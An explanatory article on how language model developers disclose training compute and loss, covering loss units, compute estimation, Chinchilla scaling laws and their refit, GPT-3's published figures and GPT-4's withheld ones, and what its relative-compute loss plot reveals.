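# Training compute and loss disclosure by language model developers

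## What training compute and loss measure

Training compute and loss are two basic measurements of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make the model. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. For most commercial models, developers publish results on standard tests (benchmarks) but neither of these measurements. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs "rarely share this kind of data". The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, described such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Outsiders therefore rely on partial information, such as a model's size from one document, a chip count from another,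 or a plot with no numbers on one axis.

### From text to a trained model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The models discussed here have billions of them.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many billions of such predictions, the developer has a base model, which later stages turn into a product. The most important of these stages is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers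 or completed tasks.

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model takes 10²³ FLOP or more.

Loss, or cross-entropy, is the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers normally measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

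Loss describes only the base model. In a November 2026 OpenAI essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki points out that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

### Loss on one sentence

Suppose a tokenizer cuts the sentence "The kettle began to whistle" into five tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities below, which are made up for illustration. The table gives each penalty in nats (natural logarithm) and in bits (logarithm to base 2). One bit is 0.693 nats. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte of storage.

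| Token | Bytes (with leading space) | Probability | Penalty in nats | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| kettle | 7 | 1/1,024 | 6.93 | 10 |
| began | 6 | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| to | 3 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| whistle | 8 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | | 15.25 | 22 |

The loss is 15.25 divided by 5 tokens, or 3.05 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^3.05, or about 21. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 21 tokens. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" therefore means the loss. Bits per byte is the same total penalty, converted to bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Here that is 22 bits divided by 27 bytes, or 0.81.

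Real measurements average over far more text. Even the "small" validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) contains 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, Reddit posts and computer code.

### Different tokenizers, different texts

If another tokenizer splits the same sentence into seven tokens, with "kettle" and "whistle" in two pieces each, and a second model gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, the total penalty is still 22 bits. Averaged over seven tokens, that is a loss of 2.18 nats per token and a perplexity of 8.8. The second model looks much better, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well.

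Bits per byte removes this distortion, because the byte count belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) rests its conversion between units on the observation that the information in a test text is the same however one divides it. The conversion is a multiplication:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × loss per token (in bits)

Both versions of the kettle sentence come out at 0.81. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that a sentence usually has several possible token sequences but the tokenizer only ever produces one of them, so the small probability the model places on the others still isn't counted toward the sentence.

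A more serious objection is that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though researchers often describe it as independent; *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) uses the term "tokenization-agnostic". In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), Schaeffer and Koyejo tested untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary and would all score the same if the measure were neutral. The models' scores differ because a larger vocabulary raises the penalty per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. The best score comes at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English before any training. That figure probably overstates the problem for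 finished models, which do not spread their probability evenly, but it does rule out treating small differences in bits per byte as differences in quality.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared models of one network design, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte hardly correlated with benchmark results. The strongest correlation, on a set of school mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The models all had between about 1 and 1.6 billion parameters, so the finding concerns models of similar size. It does not contradict the broad pattern in OpenAI's account, in which loss has fallen as ability has risen from GPT-2 onwards.

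Converting losses to the same unit doesn't make them comparable when the test texts differ. Some text is easier to predict, and a model does better on the kinds of text its developer trained it on. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase and acknowledges that this is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Anthropic uses other data. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan cautions that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' plots but not their heights.

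Two models' losses can be compared directly only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Microsoft made such a comparison by running its own base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The two companies already shared a tokenizer. The newsletter thezvi, which reproduces Microsoft's announcement, also relays a concern that losses might not be comparable even among OpenAI's own models, since the company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

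### Three plots that share a name

People use "loss curve" for three different plots, and an outsider learns something different from each.

A training curve plots a single model's loss against the tokens or FLOP used so far in training. If the horizontal axis has numbers, readers can see how long the run was. The curve also shows whether the loss was still falling when the developer stopped. It doesn't show how good a shorter run would have been, because training software shrinks the parameter updates on a schedule that runs to the planned end. The loss halfway through is therefore higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ended there.

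Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. They trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with schedules of different lengths. At each level of compute, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached. All of these losses came from the last 15 percent of a run.

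A scaling curve plots the losses of many models against training compute, with one point per model at or near the end of its run. It shows how much the loss falls as compute increases. If both axes have numbers, anyone who learns a later model's loss on the same text can also estimate how much compute the same training method would have needed to reach it. Without numbers on the compute axis, a reader can still see that the relationship is smooth, but not how much compute any model took.

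A loss trend plots the final losses of successive models against their dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, uses one that covers 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The "pretraining loss curve" that Kaplan published for Anthropic is also a loss trend. A loss trend shows how fast a developer's base models are improving, but it doesn't separate the causes, because compute, data and training methods all changed from one model to the next.

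### Counting the compute

An outsider can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines.

The estimate from the model needs its size and the length of its training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's answer.

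For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It is less accurate for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens, where it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP against 6.3 × 10²³ from the itemised count. The estimate can therefore be off by a fifth even when the developer has published the parameter and token counts.

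Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N must be the number of active parameters, not the total. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. For example, Chinchilla's training went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

The estimate from the machines needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

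Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 1, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. A hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at a utilisation of 0.35 would use 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip count and dates may come from a press release or a court filing, but utilisation is usually a guess. Guessing 0.5 instead would raise the estimate to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

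Readers can combine the formulas to estimate a number that the developer left out. If the model in the invented case has 400 billion active parameters, dividing 2.7 × 10²⁵ by 6 × 400 billion gives about 11 trillion training tokens. Used this way, both formulas cover only pretraining and exclude compute for reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments.

### From compute to loss

Scaling laws connect the two measurements. The simplest is a power law:

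L = a + b × C^(−c)

L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant a is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used, b sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and c sets how quickly that part shrinks. Researchers find a, b and c by training a series of small models and fitting the formula to their losses.

Hoffmann and colleagues split compute into its two ingredients, model size and data. Their formula, which the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law, is

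L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann et al. (2022) modeled loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which they interpret as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited number of tokens. They fitted the five constants to the losses of more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. A 2020 study led by Kaplan had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens.

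The printed constants are not safe to use. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. Their fit came out differently:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted |
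|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit was off for two reasons. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens, and the fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The refitted version agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, and with their two other methods of analysis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-tested the advice on model size and data and found it sound.

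Other scaling laws are less settled. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices of formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers do not report these choices.

If a developer splits its compute optimally between model size and training data, the Chinchilla formula reduces to the simple power law, with c equal to αβ/(α + β). With the refitted constants, c is about 0.18. Using ten times the compute then cuts the loss above the floor by a third, and halving that loss takes nearly 50 times the compute.

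The constants apply only to one body of text and one tokenizer. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on the company's own code, far below the 1.69 or 1.82 that the formula treats as the lower limit.

For a fixed test text and tokenizer, loss depends on compute and on method, meaning everything else about the training, including the split between model size and data, the quality of the data, and the design of the network. Someone who knows two of loss, compute and method can therefore infer something about the third. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute, but the refitted formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. The whole difference comes from method, since Chinchilla is a smaller model trained on more data. By the same formula, a model with the better split could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

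Researchers express such savings as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the method uses it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. An outsider who knows a model's loss and compute can therefore tell whether its developer has better methods than those used to derive a published scaling law. If only the compute is known, an outsider can predict the loss by assuming the developer uses ordinary methods.

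The least reliable inference is from loss back to compute, because c is so small. Near Chinchilla's position on the curve, a loss of 1.96 instead of 1.97 corresponds to about 45 percent more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the colours in a figure to a precision of 0.01, so reading error alone could shift a compute estimate by that much. An unnoticed improvement in method would shift it further.

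## GPT-3: a commercial model with its training figures printed

From 2020 to early 2023, developers of the largest language models usually described a model's training in the paper announcing it. OpenAI did so for GPT-3 in May 2020, although GPT-3 was also a product. Less than a year later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) noted that GPT-3 was being sold commercially.

### The GPT-3 paper

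Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described eight models. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, the one people usually mean by GPT-3, had 175 billion. OpenAI trained each of them on 300 billion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The text came from five sources:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens drawn (share × 300 billion) | Tokens in the source | Passes, as printed |
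|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 180 billion | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 66 billion | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 24 billion | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 24 billion | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9 billion | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI started from 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, dropping near-duplicates and favouring pages that resembled its hand-picked sources. Each source's share of the training data is not proportional to its size, because OpenAI drew more often on the text it considered better and accepted a little memorisation as a result.

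The last column should equal the tokens drawn from each source divided by the size of that source. For WebText2, 66 billion tokens drawn from a source of 19 billion would be about 3.5 passes, but the printed figure is 2.9, and rounding does not explain the difference.

For compute, Brown and colleagues gave 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

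and the small difference disappears with the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the appendix shows that OpenAI got its figure from the same multiplication. It also left out the attention step, in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, on the grounds that this usually takes less than 10 percent of the total. The real number could therefore be as high as about 3.5 × 10²³. Anyone could have worked out the published compute figure from the parameter and token counts, and it was those two numbers that only OpenAI could supply.

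The paper also plotted held-out loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Each line is one model's training curve, and the lower edge of all the lines together is a scaling curve, which shows the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. Brown and colleagues used it to test whether the power law that OpenAI had found in smaller models would continue for another hundredfold increase in compute, and they saw at most a slight departure.

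OpenAI reported GPT-3's loss on few standard test texts. On the Penn Tree Bank, a set of old Wall Street Journal articles, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, which is a loss of 3.02 nats per token. OpenAI left out four tests drawn from Wikipedia and another large test because the training data contained much or all of their text. A bug had stopped its filter from removing test passages from long documents such as books, and it considered retraining too expensive.

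### The papers that followed

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published more about its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher than OpenAI had about GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives the make-up of the training data, the number of chips, the hours of training and an itemised count of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the later Chinchilla model on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions. Meta's LLaMA models came last, in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) does not give a FLOP total but includes everything needed to calculate one.

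| Model | Parameters and training tokens | Compute | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion; 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Five sources with shares | Held-out loss against compute, for models of many sizes |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion; 300 billion | 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP | Six sources with shares | Bits per byte on many texts; curves during training, incomplete for the largest models |
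| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion; 1.4 trillion | Same budget as Gopher, restated as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | Six sources with shares | Bits per byte on many texts; curves for the smaller scaling runs |
| LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion; 1.4 trillion | Chip-hours only; the rule gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | Seven sources with shares, all public | Training loss against tokens, for four models |

Google's PaLM (April 2022) was the largest model of the period, with 540 billion parameters. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists its training data as 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media conversations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives PaLM's training compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the same figure.

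Published figures for the training compute of Gopher, a well-documented model, differ by about a quarter. Rae and colleagues included recomputation in their count. To save memory, their software discarded intermediate results and calculated them again, which raised the total by a third. Without that step, their count would be about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the rule's 5.0 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues restated the figure as 5.76 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.46 × 10²³ because it assumes 325 billion training tokens instead of 300 billion. The discrepancy is larger for Google's LaMDA, which has 168 billion training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' table and 674 billion in *Emergent Abilities*.

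Two of the papers also show how fast the chips ran, which outsiders normally have to guess. Gopher took 920 hours to train on 4,096 Google chips, or about 4.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per chip. Touvron and colleagues reported that their code processed 380 tokens per second on each Nvidia A100 chip when training the 65-billion-parameter model. At 6 × 65.2 billion FLOP per token, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

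LLaMA's loss plot shows training curves for four models, with the two smaller ones running to 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones to 1.4 trillion. The loss is measured on the training text, which gives a fair estimate of held-out loss as long as the model trains on each text only once. LLaMA trained on its books and Wikipedia more than twice, but these made up only 9 percent of the mix.

The bits-per-byte results allowed comparisons between companies. On a test set of computer code, GPT-3 scored 0.645, Gopher 0.377 and Chinchilla 0.337. On one set of web pages, GPT-3 did better than both, scoring 0.624 against Gopher's 0.677 and Chinchilla's 0.647. Rae and colleagues took the GPT-3 scores from papers by other groups, not from OpenAI. They also warned that their filter had not removed the texts in some test sets from Gopher's training data, because those test sets were newer than the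 data.

Publication also exposed an inconsistency in Gopher's reported perplexity. Hoffmann and colleagues list it as 7.75 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 7.16 for Chinchilla. Rae and colleagues had reported 8.12 for Gopher on WikiText and 7.75 on a different test, Curation Corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues may have copied the wrong column or used a new measurement.

### What others did with the figures

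Developers first published loss against model size and compute as a planning tool. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute, and recommended training very large models on modest amounts of data. OpenAI used these laws to help choose GPT-3's size and amount of training text. Other developers then copied this approach. Gopher, AI21's Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, although the largest model was about three times the size of the smallest.

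The published losses showed a problem with this recipe. When Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Gopher did worse than the line predicted on many of the test texts. They suggested that Gopher was undertrained or that the power law stopped holding at that size. A few months later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher was undertrained and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

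"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" identified a flaw in the method Kaplan and colleagues used. They gave all their models the same training schedule and read losses from partway through, where losses are higher than they would be if the schedule had ended there. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they are, and contributed to the advice to grow models faster than data.

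OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and token count, so Hoffmann and colleagues could apply their result to it. They estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens (3.7 trillion in their table, 4.2 trillion in their text), at least 12 times what GPT-3 received.

Meta then used the Chinchilla figures to choose the sizes of its LLaMA models, but Touvron and colleagues wanted models that were cheap to run. A small model trained for longer can match the quality of a larger one and is cheaper to run. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Chinchilla had 20, while LLaMA had 21 in its largest model and about 150 in its smallest. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 200 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model. These results are consistent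 because the 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses.

Outsiders could use a published plot even without the underlying data. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took LLaMA's losses and benchmark scores from the published figures and plotted one against the other for six question-answering and common-sense tests. Models of all four sizes fell on the same line, so models with the same loss had roughly the same ability, whatever their size. However, during the first tenth of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The comparison is fair because all four models shared a tokenizer and a training mix.

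Other researchers used the compute figures to track the growth of the field. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) compiled the training compute of 123 milestone systems and used it as a measurable proxy for progress. Such a collection depends on developers publishing either total compute or the numbers needed to calculate it.

The figures also made energy estimates possible, though with less certainty. Two months after the GPT-3 paper, *Carbontracker* (2020) divided 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by an assumed speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each V100, which gives about 310 chips running for 90 days. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) used the same compute figure but assumed a speed of 2.8 × 10¹³ for the same type of chip, at which the run would need about 1,440 chips to finish in the same time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* used OpenAI's own measurements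 of chip speed and power use, and arrived at 1,287 megawatt-hours. *Astronomia ex machina* made the same kind of estimate for PaLM, but a footnote added later explains that GPT-4 could not be compared because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training.

### What the developers held back

Of these developers, only Meta relied solely on public text, and the others did not release what they had collected. Brown and colleagues describe Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora". The two corpora supplied 16 percent of GPT-3's training tokens, but the paper gives neither their titles nor their origins. Rae and colleagues filled in a detailed questionnaire about Gopher's data and answered "No" when asked whether DeepMind would distribute it. Touvron and colleagues complained that most developers used data that was private or poorly described. Their two examples, "Books – 2TB"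 and "Social media conversations", match entries for DeepMind's models and PaLM.

The published compute totals also cover only the final run. Rae and colleagues called theirs a lower bound that leaves out development work and interruptions. Among these developers, only Meta gives a sense of the rest in its paper. It estimated that the final runs of the four LLaMA models used 777 megawatt-hours and that the whole project, which ran 2,048 chips for about five months, used 2,638. More than two thirds of the energy was therefore used outside those four runs.

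The GPT-3 paper gives the type of chip but not how many OpenAI used or for how long, so the energy estimates rely on an assumed speed. OpenAI also kept the model's parameters private, as DeepMind did with Gopher's, while Meta released LLaMA's to researchers.

OpenAI disclosed less about its commercial models than about its research models. It sold access to models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, but the names did not show which of the eight sizes each one was. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, ran the four models on standard tests and compared the results with the scores Brown and colleagues had published for each size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Davinci had a perplexity of 2.97 against 3.00 for the 175-billion-parameter model, and Curie and the 6.7-billion-parameter model both had 4.00. Babbage and Ada scored similarly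 to the models of 1.3 billion and 350 million parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not "ironclad evidence".

OpenAI later published an index that supports three of the four. According to *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the index lists Davinci at 175 billion parameters, Curie at 6.7 billion and Babbage at 1 billion, and omits Ada. The person who started the thread had found a research paper that gave 13 billion for Curie and 6.7 billion for Babbage, and asked OpenAI which sizes were right.

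## GPT-4: compute withheld, and a loss plot without a compute scale

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than three years after the GPT-3 paper. The accompanying 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains long tables of exam results but almost nothing about training. OpenAI published no parameter count, token count or compute figure for the model.

### What the technical report left out

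OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It described the model in general terms as a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI pretrained it on public data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from other companies. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's judgements of its answers.

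| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 technical report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Data sources | Five, with shares | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Chips | Nvidia V100, number not given | Withheld |
| Loss | Held-out loss against compute in FLOP | Final loss against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's |

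OpenAI disclosed a few details about the training data when it reported benchmark results. It had searched the data for test questions so that it could discount scores that might come from memorization. It found that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had been included by accident, and dropped that benchmark from its results. It also said it had deliberately included part of the training portion of GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in the pretraining data.

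OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### Competition now, safety later

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, ranked the two reasons in interviews that week. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported Sutskever's explanation that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do harm.

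Sutskever was more explicit with The Verge, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, 2023, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI's staff a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same.

The following month he spoke at Stanford University. According to the summary of Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepts that open models keep power from concentrating among their builders, but thinks it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future ones. He also says that current capability is "not that high". By his account, then, the safety argument for secrecy in 2023 was mostly about what later models might do.

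OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. When Vincent asked why the policy had changed, Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong," and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Sutskever's argument was mainly about releasing models and the methods for building them, not about publishing compute totals. A compute total isn't enough to run or rebuild GPT-4, but a competitor could use it to judge how much to spend, so the commercial reason for withholding it is stronger than the safety reason. He treated all the withheld items alike, telling Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

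Jakub Pachocki, who has since become OpenAI's chief scientist, also told Kahn he thought GPT-4's larger size and additional pretraining data partly explained its better accuracy. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, said in another interview with Kahn that OpenAI had spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use.

### The objections

Most of the early criticism concerned the data. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need some idea of what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep such information private, but he worried about the precedent because outside researchers would struggle to suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about. Sutskever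 conceded that there was "merit" in having more people study such models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for that purpose.

Scientists also objected that they could not build on the work. *GPT-4 is here* (*Nature*, 2023) described the model's engineering as "cloaked in secrecy". In an extract from that article at Library Learning Space, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, calls closed models "dead-ends in science" because only OpenAI can keep building on its research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, complained in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM that companies were "substituting press releases for science".

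Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone. She wanted agreed practices, and independent third parties to scrutinise the risks.

None of these critics asked specifically for the compute figure. Its absence matters most for estimating cost and energy use. Kahn and Vincent both listed the model's carbon footprint or energy use among the details OpenAI had withheld. Researchers had estimated GPT-3's energy use from its published FLOP total, but no one could do the same for GPT-4.

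### The loss plot

The technical report does contain one plot of loss against compute, which OpenAI included to show that it could predict a very large model's performance before training it. Developers tune small models by trial and error, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat, so the training set-up has to work at full size the first time.

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured each one's final loss on code from its internal codebase. It then fitted a power law with a floor, L = a + b × C^(−c), which OpenAI writes as aC^b + c, to the small models only. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any partial results, it extended the fitted curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was close to the curve. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

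OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. It says in one place that they were trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and in its account of the loss prediction that they used "at most 10,000x less". Given GPT-4's likely training compute, a model trained with 10,000 times less would have used roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute.

OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures when comparing models of very different sizes. It measured loss on its own codebase, a large and convenient body of text that was not in the training set. In a later discussion, quoted at length in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff likewise said they know the code "is not out there", so no model can have memorised it. Because the code is private, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

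OpenAI made a second set of predictions about HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training had finished. The formula was

−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reported that the other groups did almost as well, except for the easiest, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast.

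The horizontal axis of both plots shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so an outsider can't read absolute compute from either one. GPT-4 sits at 1, and a model with a thousandth of its compute sits at 0.001.

### What a reader can recover

Let C₄ be GPT-4's training compute in FLOP and r a model's position on the horizontal axis. Then C = C₄ × r, and the power law becomes

L = a + b × (C₄ × r)^(−c) = a + [b × C₄^(−c)] × r^(−c)

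Everything in the square brackets is constant, so it acts as a single number, m:

L = a + m × r^(−c), where m = b × C₄^(−c)

A reader can find a, m and c from three points on the fitted line. Take the losses at r = 1, 1/100 and 1/10,000, and call them L₁, L₂ and L₃. Each hundredfold reduction in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, 100^c. The floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, which leaves

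100^c = (L₃ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₁)

Suppose the three readings are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 (invented, to keep the arithmetic simple). The ratio is 1.0/0.5 = 2, so c is about 0.15. The constant m is (L₂ − L₁)/(100^c − 1) = 0.5, and the floor a is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

These constants show how much of the loss more compute can still remove, and how quickly. In the invented case, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and the same training method would have a loss of 1.5 + 0.5/1.41, or about 1.85. A competitor who had read only the plot could therefore judge whether OpenAI was likely to gain from building a larger model.

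GPT-4's compute stays unknown, because it appears only inside m. For any value of C₄, some value of b gives exactly the same curve. The table shows two possibilities for the invented readings:

| Position r | Loss | Compute if C₄ = 2 × 10²⁵ | Compute if C₄ = 2 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | 2.0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 1/100 | 2.5 | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 1/10,000 | 3.5 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
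| Value of b | | about 3,200 | about 1,600 |

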